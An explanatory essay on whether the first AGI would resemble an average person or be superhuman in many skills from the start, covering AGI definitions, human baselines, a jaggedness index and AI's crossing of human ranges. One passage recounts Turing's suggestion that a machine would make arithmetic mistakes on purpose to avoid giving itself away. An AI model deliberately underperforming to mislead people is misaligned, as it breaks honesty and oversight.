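# Would the first AGI match an average person or exceed people in some skills from the start?

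## What is compared: AGI, the average person and a profile of skills

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can. Researchers disagree about what the first such systems will be like. They might be about as able as an average person at most things, or they might be far better than people at some things from the start and worse at others.

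Suppose two AI systems are scored on ten skills, including mental arithmetic, essay writing, map reading and remembering what a colleague said last week. System A scores at the human median in all ten. System B does better than nearly everyone in five and worse than nearly everyone in the other five. If B's highs and lows are equally extreme, the two systems have the same average. A could take over much of the thinking an ordinary person does in a day, at an ordinary standard. B could do things no employee ever did, but would fail at any job that relies on even one of its weak skills. Both are "human-level" on average, so the phrase is not much use on its own.

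Predicting whether the first AGI will match an average person or exceed people in some skills requires a definition of AGI, a choice of whom to compare it with, and a measure of how uneven a set of skills is.

### Where AGI begins

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, in an article on military technology. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001, as a name for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI. Although Legg is a co-author, the paper criticises his early wording for not specifying which tasks and which people it meant.

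Their own proposal is a grid with two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks over which it performs that well. Performance comes in five levels above "no AI":

| Level | Performance required | A narrow system at this level (2023 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
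| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly's spelling and grammar checker |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

To count as general at a given level, a system has to perform at that level over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including what the group calls metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. In 2023 the group rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI" because they were competent at short essays and simple code but still at the emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy. A general system at the superhuman level is called artificial superintelligence (ASI) and would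 be far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the best match for most older ideas of AGI. A Competent AGI must reach at least the median of skilled adults on *most* cognitive tasks, and it may be expert, virtuoso or superhuman at any of them. System A would pass if its ten medians were medians of skilled people. System B would fail because half its skills fall short. A system near the median in a few skills and far above everybody in the rest would also pass, so the first AGI need not be average under this definition. The group declined to put a number on "most", but expected the share of tasks to be very high and probably short of 100%, since individual people are also uneven in their skills and still count as generally intelligent.

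OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that this definition requires both breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every step. The comparison is presumably with people who now do the job for a living, and the system has to outperform them, not just match them. Morris and colleagues accordingly place OpenAI's threshold near their Virtuoso level, two levels above Competent. They like economic value as a measure but think it leaves gaps. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence are part of intelligence but may have no clear price. A system also produces economic value only once someone deploys it, so the measure could miss a system that can already do the work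 but faces legal or social obstacles.

The two definitions therefore give different answers even before any system is tested. A system that only matches the median skilled adult at most tasks is an AGI at DeepMind's Competent level. It would not qualify under OpenAI's charter, and any system that did would by definition be above average at most paid work. Some of the disagreement over what the first AGI will look like comes from this difference in definitions.

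Other thresholds differ even more. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, includes two that aren't based on skills: $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. METR uses the term AGI only for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last months.

The companies don't hold themselves to a fixed definition of AGI either. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide for themselves, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). The launch materials contained no formal claim that it had. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026),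 and Siegler himself concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said much the same a few days before the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. In April, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone in *Our principles* without defining AGI.

### Which people, and with what in their hands

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few examples. Human performance on it depends on how one counts. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people attempting the puzzles, participants solved on average 47.8% of the evaluation tasks at the first attempt and 64.2% within three attempts, but 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one participant. A model that scored 80% would therefore be ahead of the average participant and well behind the participants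 as a group. The 64.2% figure is also uncertain because some people dropped out partway. Depending on how they would have done, the true average could be anywhere from about 56% to 69%.

The result also depends on which population the system is compared with. The median adult in the world cannot translate a letter from Portuguese into English. The median adult who speaks both languages can do it passably, a working translator does it well, and the best of several translators does it better still. A clumsy translation program is far better than the median adult in the world but worse than the other three.

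"Levels of AGI" compares AI systems with skilled adults. It would compare a system's English writing, for example, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. That seems fair for any single task, but no human being meets the standard across most tasks, because nobody is at once a passable translator, tax adviser, programmer and radiologist. A "Competent AGI" would match the median practitioner in nearly everything, which is a good deal more than an average person can do.

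Experts set a higher standard for comparison than the average person does. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running. It recruited 24 people with direct experience of the topics, some of whom had recently been at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Oxford, and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted as the human score. A system could fall short of that score on every task and still do better than almost any randomly chosen adult.

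The comparison also depends on which tools each side may use. The *TasteVal* experts wrote code with the same AI model that the systems under test used, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Other rules would also be reasonable. Morris and colleagues left open which tools people should have and suggested that the answer may depend on the task. To learn whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, one would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is how people now drive. AI systems also depend on a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, under a standard test that discarded its reasoning after every move. It scored 99.9% with a harness that let it keep that reasoning. Business Standard notes that the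 model was identical in both runs. Human testers, who can remember their earlier moves, solve essentially all of these environments.

A claim that a model is "at human level" needs many details about how the model was compared with people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, lists some of these details. Developers who publish a human comparison should describe how they recruited the people, report any differences between the human test and the AI test, and justify the summary figure if it is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model.

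An average-person baseline is the natural yardstick for whether early AGI would resemble an ordinary person. This baseline is the median or mean score of a representative sample of adults on the same task under the same conditions, but few good ones exist.

### Ten faculties and a percentile

A second Google DeepMind group has drawn up a plan for collecting them. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, complain that earlier attempts, among them the ten-domain AGI score that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. From psychology and neuroscience they derive ten faculties that they think a general system needs. Eight are building blocks:

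- perception
- generation (producing speech, text, movements or computer actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking)
- executive functions (planning, inhibition and switching flexibly between approaches)

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others. The taxonomy covers what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine can score well on memory without remembering the way a brain does.

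The protocol has three stages. First, testers run the system on a broad suite of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the answers cannot have been in the system's training data, and an independent party should check the tasks. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten percentages form a capability profile.

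Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative human sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. They set this minimum because real-world work calls on knowledge that people mostly acquire through schooling. This is a lower standard than the skilled adults used in the Levels of AGI scheme and is closer to the ordinary meaning of "average person", though it excludes everyone who left school earlier.

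The paper describes three profiles a system might have. The first falls below the human median in at least one of ten faculties, and a system with this profile will probably struggle in some real situations. The second is above the median in all ten faculties. The third reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, so the system would match almost anyone in the sample at anything the tests cover. The published charts illustrate the method with hypothetical systems and contain no measurements of real models.

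Half of people are above the median in any one faculty, but far fewer are above it in all ten, so the middle profile is a more demanding standard than it seems. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. The real share is higher because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in eleven would be above all ten medians. A machine that only just reached the median in every faculty would therefore be unusually well-rounded by human standards.

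The ten faculties do not include speed, since it depends partly on hardware and networks, and Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately. A system with median scores that finished six hours of a person's work in one minute would not be much like an average colleague. AI systems also have a few abilities with no human counterpart, such as perceiving through LiDAR (laser ranging), which cannot be ranked against human scores.

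The bigger obstacle is that much of the testing material does not exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, DeepMind's announcement of the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. One winner, zxsimon, describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* how he built simple turn-based games for the executive-functions track. In one, the player gathers resources and the goal changes halfway through. In another, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. Several models did poorly at the games, and one wrote that its plan was a mistake before carrying on with it. All five of his human testers found the second set of games trivial. Five people are enough to suggest that a game is easy for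 humans, but working out a model's percentile among adults would take a far larger and more varied group.

### Putting a number on unevenness

A capability profile shows how uneven system B's skills are, but comparing many systems, or one developer's models over time, calls for a single number. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest one in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. Meredith Ringel Morris also led the Levels of AGI paper. AI is commonly called "jagged" when it does expert work on hard problems but fails at things most people find simple.

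The calculation starts by putting every skill on the same human scale. For each task, take the model's score, subtract the human mean, and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that mean:

z = (model score − human mean) / human standard deviation

A z of 0 is the human average. If human scores follow a normal distribution, a z of 1 beats about 84% of people, a z of 2 about 98% and a z of 3 about 99.9%. A machine can be so far ahead on one task that its score there would outweigh all its others, so z is clipped at a limit, for instance 3 in either direction.

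The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those clipped z-scores across the N tasks in the profile:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where z̄ is their mean. If people's scores are symmetrical, so that median and mean coincide, system A has a z of 0 everywhere and a J of 0. Give system B a z of 3 in five skills and −3 in the other five, and its mean is also 0 while its J is 3, the highest value possible with that limit. J carries no information about how able a system is. One that stood two standard deviations above people in every skill would have a J of 0, and so would one that stood two below. It has to be read next to the mean and next to the floor, which is the level of the weakest skill in the set.

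People's skills are uneven too, so the method compares the model with a population rather than an individual. J measures how far the model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from that of people in general, and a model with the same pattern counts as smooth. Morris and colleagues write that human-level AI need not be human-like.

One worked example uses two Google models from 2025 and two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 is a fifteen-question American mathematics contest for secondary-school students.

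| Model | Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. It fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82), while the mean z rose from 0.49 to 1.38. On these two tests, then, the newer model was more capable and its performance was more even. The gap narrowed only because the puzzle score rose from well below the human average to somewhat above it. The small gain in mathematics partly offset this, because the mathematics score was already the higher of the two.

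Two tests cannot describe a general system, and the paper presents the numbers to illustrate its method, without endorsing either benchmark. The two z-scores in each pair also measure distance from different sorts of people. The AIME average comes from students who were invited because they did well in an earlier contest, a group the paper labels "expert". The ARC-AGI-1 average comes from the *H-ARC* participants, who did not have to qualify in this way.

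Redoing the sums with an average adult as the baseline shows how much this matters. An average adult would probably get few, if any, of the fifteen AIME questions right. Both models would then reach the ceiling of 3 in mathematics, and J would be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would still be the smoother one, but both would look much more jagged than before. The ceiling also hides how far the models are above people, since anything beyond 3 counts as 3. The puzzle score is just as sensitive to the baseline. The human average of 64.2% allows three attempts. With the first-attempt average of 47.8% and the same spread, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z would rise from −1.02 to about −0.3, a little below average instead of far below it.

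## The view that the first AGI will resemble an average person

To resemble an average person, a system has to be about average at everything, with both its best and worst skills near the human median. Its mean z-score and jaggedness index would then both be close to zero. This is easy to confuse with being at least average at everything, which is a weaker condition. A system that keeps a household budget as well as the median adult, and knows more law, chemistry and programming than anyone alive, would meet the weaker condition without resembling an ordinary person.

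Many people who forecast "human-level" AI claim only that it will be at least as capable as the average person, but readers tend to picture an AI with ordinary abilities.

### From Turing's child machine to the median co-worker

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed that programmers simulate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to write an adult mind directly. The goal was a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that Turing thought sixty programmers could do the job in fifty years.

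Turing's machine would only have looked ordinary, because it would already have been far better than the average person at arithmetic. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the reply comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine playing this game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would give it away.

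Decades later, Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also described a machine that would begin as a baby and learn from watching films and playing with things, according to Horgan's *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*.

Minsky is also the supposed source of the best-known forecast of a machine that matches an average person. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke and play office politics. But it would match an average person only briefly, because Minsky is also quoted as saying that it would then begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have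 incalculable powers a few months after that.

Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser (2016) collected the evidence in a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the scientists who led the robot project, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Turing "Ronald". It claims that the robot could explore the moon alone for months, but the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

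Minsky later said that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who thought human-level AI was four to four hundred years away. Muehlhauser found no trace of this before 1981, so it may not be what Minsky thought in 1970. He had certainly been optimistic before then. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond them. He didn't mention an average person in either statement, so that detail may well have been Darrach's.

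Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that people usually quote this without its context. Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or face-to-face contact. He expected machines to be able to do every job but to be much better at some than at others. In 1972, a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the "adult human level". About 27% answered within 20 years and 42% more than 50 years. These answers are harder to interpret because "adult human level" could mean at least that level or about that level.

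The modern version of this view comes from Sam Altman of OpenAI. New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) quotes him as saying that AGI, for him, is "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". The article doesn't date the quote, and International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* attributes it to a then-recent interview with the New Yorker.

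Altman defined AGI as the equivalent of a median human co-worker in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, in an interview with the investor Reid Hoffman at a summit held by the venture-capital firm Greylock. Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a summary of the recording, places the definition about 27 minutes in, in a passage on the confusion that different definitions of AGI cause. Altman said the AGI could do anything one would be happy to have a remote colleague do, including learning to be a doctor or a good programmer. That is already a high standard for a median human, since few people could learn to be either on request.

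In the same conversation, which Hoffman published as a transcript in *AI for the Next Era*, Altman said that the biggest mistake people were making was to expect language models only to repeat what people had already done. He expected them to add to scientific knowledge. So the median human makes more sense as his minimum for calling a system AGI than as a prediction of what the system would be like.

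His later statements move further from comparing AGI to an average person. By the time he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", TIME was explaining the term with the stricter definition in the company's charter. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 he said OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was, and that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models that could do things people cannot. Later, on a podcast covered by Windows Central, he proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and moving on to defining superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had used a higher standard than the average person in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

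### Human data, human effort and human proportions

A stronger case can be made for an average-person AGI than these people made. Today's models learn mainly from text, pictures and code that people produced. Developers want to sell a dependable worker, so they have a reason to improve whatever their systems do worst. People are also the only general learners anyone has seen, so perhaps any general learner would have roughly the same relative strengths and weaknesses. If all this is right, the pattern of a system's scores should become more like a person's as the scores rise, and the system becomes an AGI when they reach the human median.

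A model that learns to predict what people write picks up their languages, facts, arguments and common mistakes. But it learns from many people, such as radiologists and tax advisers, and can end up with broader knowledge than any of them. The written record is also not a fair sample of what ordinary people can do. People mostly write about things they know, and editors correct much of what they publish. A lot of everyday competence, such as noticing that a colleague is annoyed or remembering where last week's conversation stopped, leaves little trace in text. A system trained on this record would therefore probably share much of people's knowledge but have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from an average person.

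Training on human data doesn't cap a system at the human level either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that predicting what a person wrote can take more ability than writing it did. He gives the example of a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list could start with the primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right has to factor each number to predict what comes next, which is far harder. Yudkowsky didn't expect models to succeed at this with large primes.

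Improving an AI's weak skills doesn't make its strong skills worse. System B, for example, has a z of 3 in five skills and −3 in the other five. If its developers raised all five weak skills to the human average and changed nothing else, J would fall from 3 to 1.5, making the system much smoother, and its mean z would rise from 0 to 1.5. The system would then be at least average at everything, but it would still beat nearly everyone at half of the skills. To make it match an average person, the developers would have to weaken its strong skills, and customers paying for expert programming would object.

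Work on AI's weaknesses could produce an AGI that resembles an average person only if its strong skills stayed near the human median while the weak ones caught up. But computers surpassed the median person at arithmetic before anyone had coined the term AGI.

The idea that a general learner would acquire skills in the same proportions as people do has a longer history. Early AI researchers believed that intelligence has a single core. According to a 1983 history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, they were sure that anyone who found the essence of great chess playing would have found the core of human thought. Chess computers later beat the world champion but could do nothing else. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already observed in 1961 that long numerical calculations were easy for computers, while pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually difficult.

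Language models are a fairer test of this view than chess computers, since a single model acquires many skills from the same training. Models' skills may well be correlated, as people's are, so that models that are better at one skill tend to be better at others. But that wouldn't determine how far above or below people they are in each skill.

People's mix of strengths and weaknesses depends on human circumstances. They have time to master only one or two professions, they can hold only a handful of items in working memory, and their sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A machine that reproduces a human brain might end up with the same mix of abilities, but there is no obvious reason to expect this of a machine that learns under different limits.

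### Copying a brain

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Its builders would scan the brain, work out which neurons connect and how strongly, and run the resulting model. If the model were accurate, it would have the scanned person's memories, talents and blind spots. This is the best case for a human-like first AGI, because the emulation would copy a person's mix of abilities rather than having to develop one through training.

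A brain emulation would have one person's profile of skills, and a project with a choice of volunteers would be unlikely to pick that person at random. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expected most emulations to be copies of a small number of unusually productive people.

Even a copy of an average person could soon stop being average in practice. If it ran at ten times human speed, it would do 250 days of work in 25 days. It would score far above the median on timed tests, though only at the median on untimed ones. Its owners could also make a thousand copies and put them to work. AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, argues that an economy in which people can create, speed up and copy human-like agents would run faster than the present one and might grow explosively.

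An early emulation could just as well be slow. Shannon warned in 1961 that a machine imitating another usually runs much more slowly than the original. He also said that the imitation requires an exact description of the original, which nobody had for the brain. In 1963 he added that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Given how far language models have come, an emulation is unlikely to be the first AGI.

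### How long an average stage would last

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that even if AI does pass through an average stage, it wouldn't stay there long. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people imagine a scale of intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that included every possible mind, the two would be almost in the same place, because they have the same kind of brain, of about the same size. An AI might therefore take many years to reach the village idiot's level but very little time to get from there to Einstein's. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared AI to a train that may pass through the human station without slowing down.

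The British mathematician I. J. Good had made a similar argument about cost in 1962, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. The date was badly wrong, but his comparison between the baby and Newton doesn't depend on it.

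The "four phases of AGI" scheme turns the same idea into a timetable, dividing AGI into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent phases. Each phase is a blurry band of unknown width, and the human-level band might be very narrow, like visible light within the electromagnetic spectrum. One tentative timetable has the human-level phase lasting from 2025 to 2028 and the moderately superhuman phase lasting seven years. The scheme allows some of a system's skills to be more advanced than its overall phase, so a "human-level" system need not resemble a person.

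AI would cross a narrow range of human ability quickly only if its progress didn't slow down along the way. Katja Grace, who has collected data on how long AI took to cross the human range at particular tasks, disputes that the crossing is generally quick.

The argument also depends on intelligence being measurable on a single scale, so that an AI enters the human range on one date and leaves it on a later one. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that intelligence has more than one dimension, and that even a pocket calculator is faster than any person at arithmetic. One commenter who wanted to keep the term conceded that AI might reach superintelligence through systems that are always obviously worse than people in some respects and better in others.

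Suppose each skill has its own scale, and AI takes four years to cross the human range on any of them. If it enters the range in mathematics two years before it does in long-term memory, both skills are in the range together for two years. If the gap is six years, the system surpasses the best mathematicians before its memory matches a forgetful person's. A set of skills can all be in the range at once only if the gap between the first and last to enter is shorter than the time a crossing takes. Faster crossings make this less likely, so if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that the human range is narrow, and skills arrive at different times, there might be no average-person stage.

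A single scale could still work if intelligence were defined as overall power to get things done in the world, whatever mix of skills produces it. An AI could then reach the level of an average person on a definite date and surpass it soon afterwards. But system B might well match an average person on this scale, even though it would be hopeless at half of what an average person does.

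## The view that the first AGI will be superhuman in many skills on arrival

Suppose the developers of system B, which has five very strong and five very weak skills, spend several years improving the weak ones. The weak skills are unlikely to all reach the human median at the same time, and the strong ones will probably keep improving. When the last weak skill reaches the median, the system will be at least average at everything for the first time, and it will be far above average at most things.

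Katja Grace (2015) argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, many will be far past the human level by the time the last one reaches it. A "human-level" AI built in 2015, for example, would have been much better than people at arithmetic. Grace thinks the term "human-level" is misleading because it makes people imagine a machine that competes with them on an even footing. Most people would call a machine extremely superhuman if it were at least as skilled as a person in every way. Grace's research group, AI Impacts (2014), had already reached the same conclusion, and AISafety.info also expects AI to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it is human-level at all of them.

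Some writers on AI safety avoid the phrase "human-equivalent" for this reason. It suggests a human balance of abilities, such as being about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic, which they think is unlikely. They prefer to compare a system with particular people in one field at a time. Chess programs were "strictly infrahuman" compared with a human master in 1966, because they could do nothing the master couldn't. By 1986 they were "infrahuman", still weaker but able to make surprising moves. A "par-human" program wins some games and loses others, and a "superhuman" one always wins, as chess programs did by 2006. Around 2016 they also became "efficient", meaning that human advice no longer improved their play. A program can be superhuman without being efficient if it beats every master but sometimes makes a move that a master can see is wrong.

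Google DeepMind researchers also expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, even though they set a modest threshold for it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent" level of the Levels of AGI scheme, although that scheme compares systems with skilled adults, not with the median of today's humans. They expect superhuman skills from the start because current models are already superhuman in many respects and lack only generality. Grace's argument is about what happens when skills develop at different rates, and Genewein and colleagues add that this has already begun to happen.

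Even if the first AGI were superhuman at many tasks, it would still fall well short of their threshold for superintelligence. To meet that threshold, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and do so in virtually all fields. A system that only reaches expert level across a broad set of tasks would, in their view, fall between AGI and superintelligence.

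### A model with ten skills

A simple model gives a rough idea of how far above people the first AGI would be. It describes a system with ten skills, the same number as the faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose to test. Each skill has a score, z, which is the number of standard deviations above the human average. The ten scores are drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation J, the jaggedness index. All ten then rise at the same pace, and in this model AGI arrives when the weakest reaches the human median.

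When ten numbers come from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the middle and the highest is 1.54 above it. So when the weakest skill is at zero:

expected average skill = 1.54 × J

expected best skill = 3.08 × J

| J | Average skill (z) | People it beats at a skill of that level | Best skill (z) | People it beats at its best skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
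| 0.2 | 0.3 | 62% | 0.6 | 73% |
| 0.91 | 1.4 | 92% | 2.8 | 99.7% |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 99% | 4.6 | All but about 1 in 500,000 |

The two larger values of J come from the worked example of the jaggedness index, which gives 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each is based on only two tests, so the table is an illustration, not a forecast. The AGI in the model would beat about 98% of people at two or three of its ten skills with a J of 0.91, and at five or six with a J of 1.5.

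The first AGI would not be superhuman at any of these skills in the strict sense of being better than every person alive. At a z of 2.8, about one person in 400 would still be better than the machine, and even at a z of 4.6, thousands of people worldwide would be. The model therefore supports the claim that the first AGI will be well above ordinary people at most things more than the claim that it will surpass everyone at many things. The stronger claim needs a larger J or some scores much higher than a normal distribution would produce. Some skills do reach such scores, but the jaggedness index caps z, which hides them.

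The same arithmetic applies to people. If the correlation between any two human skills is 0.5, one person's ten z-scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7. Someone whose weakest skill is at the median is therefore usually well above average at the others. An AGI with a J of 0.91 would be only somewhat more uneven than that person.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the scores follow a normal distribution. Here are three profiles in which the weakest skill is at the median and J is about 0.9:

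- One skill is at 3 and the other nine are at 0. The average is 0.3, so the system is close to an ordinary person with one extraordinary talent.
- The scores follow a normal distribution, and the average is about 1.4.
- Nine skills are at 3 and one is at 0. The average is 2.7, and the system is better than almost anyone at nearly everything.

The first profile could arise if most skills reached the median at about the same time and only one had got far ahead by then. We would expect the third if one persistent weakness, such as poor long-term memory, delayed AGI for years while everything else improved. Knowing J and the floor isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

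The average skill level when AGI arrives also depends on how many independent skills there are. With a hundred, the weakest would on average be 2.5 standard deviations below the middle, so a J of 0.91 would put the average skill at 2.3. If the ten skills were instead five pairs that always rose together, the average would be about 1.1. Someone who divides human ability into finer categories will therefore expect a more superhuman AGI, unless many of the categories move together.

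A less demanding definition of AGI lowers the figures. Genewein and colleagues require AGI to match the median person on most tasks, not all. If matching the median in nine skills out of ten were enough, the average skill at a J of 0.91 would be about 0.9 standard deviations above the human average, which is still better than 82% of people.

Finally, the model holds J fixed while the system improves. J could fall a long way before the last skill reached the median, and at a J of 0.2 the first AGI would be close to an average person. A J that low would be hard to reach if some skills are already far above the human range, because a single skill at 3 keeps J at 0.9 even when the other nine are at the median.

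### How long AI takes to cross the human range

J depends partly on how fast AI moves from weak to strong human performance. Suppose the dates at which AI's skills reach the human median have a standard deviation of five years, and each skill takes 40 years to go from two standard deviations below the human average to two above. Each skill then gains a tenth of a standard deviation a year, so skills that reach the median five years apart differ by only half a standard deviation, and J is 0.5. When the last of the ten skills reaches the median, the average skill is about 0.8 standard deviations above it, better than 78% of people.

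If the crossing takes four years instead of 40, J is 5, and the average skill is nearly eight standard deviations above the human average when the last skill reaches human level. Assuming human scores follow a normal distribution, no person is that far above average at anything.

AI Impacts has collected dates for several tasks:

| Task | AI enters the range | AI reaches the top | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
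| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| English draughts (checkers) | Between 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
| Detecting diabetic retinopathy, from just below expert level | 1996 | 2016 | About 20 |

Most of these dates are approximate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the 1957 date from a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The end date is firmer. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but the best program's rating didn't pass the best human's until 2006. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found little reliable evidence about early Go programs, so she could say only that they had passed human beginners by 1987. The data on draughts are also shaky, according to AI Impacts' *Time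 for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. The program Chinook never beat Marion Tinsley, but became champion in 1994 when he withdrew because of illness after six draws.

For StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, the end date marks a high professional standard, not a superhuman one. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018, but Korzekwa (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* that the comparison depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can. Ten months later, DeepMind said AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019).

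The one medical case covers only the top of the human range. Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage caused by high blood sugar, and specialists look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but her own dates are twenty years apart. A 1996 program already caught a larger share of cases than the average specialist (88% against 82%), but it was below expert level overall because it raised more false alarms.

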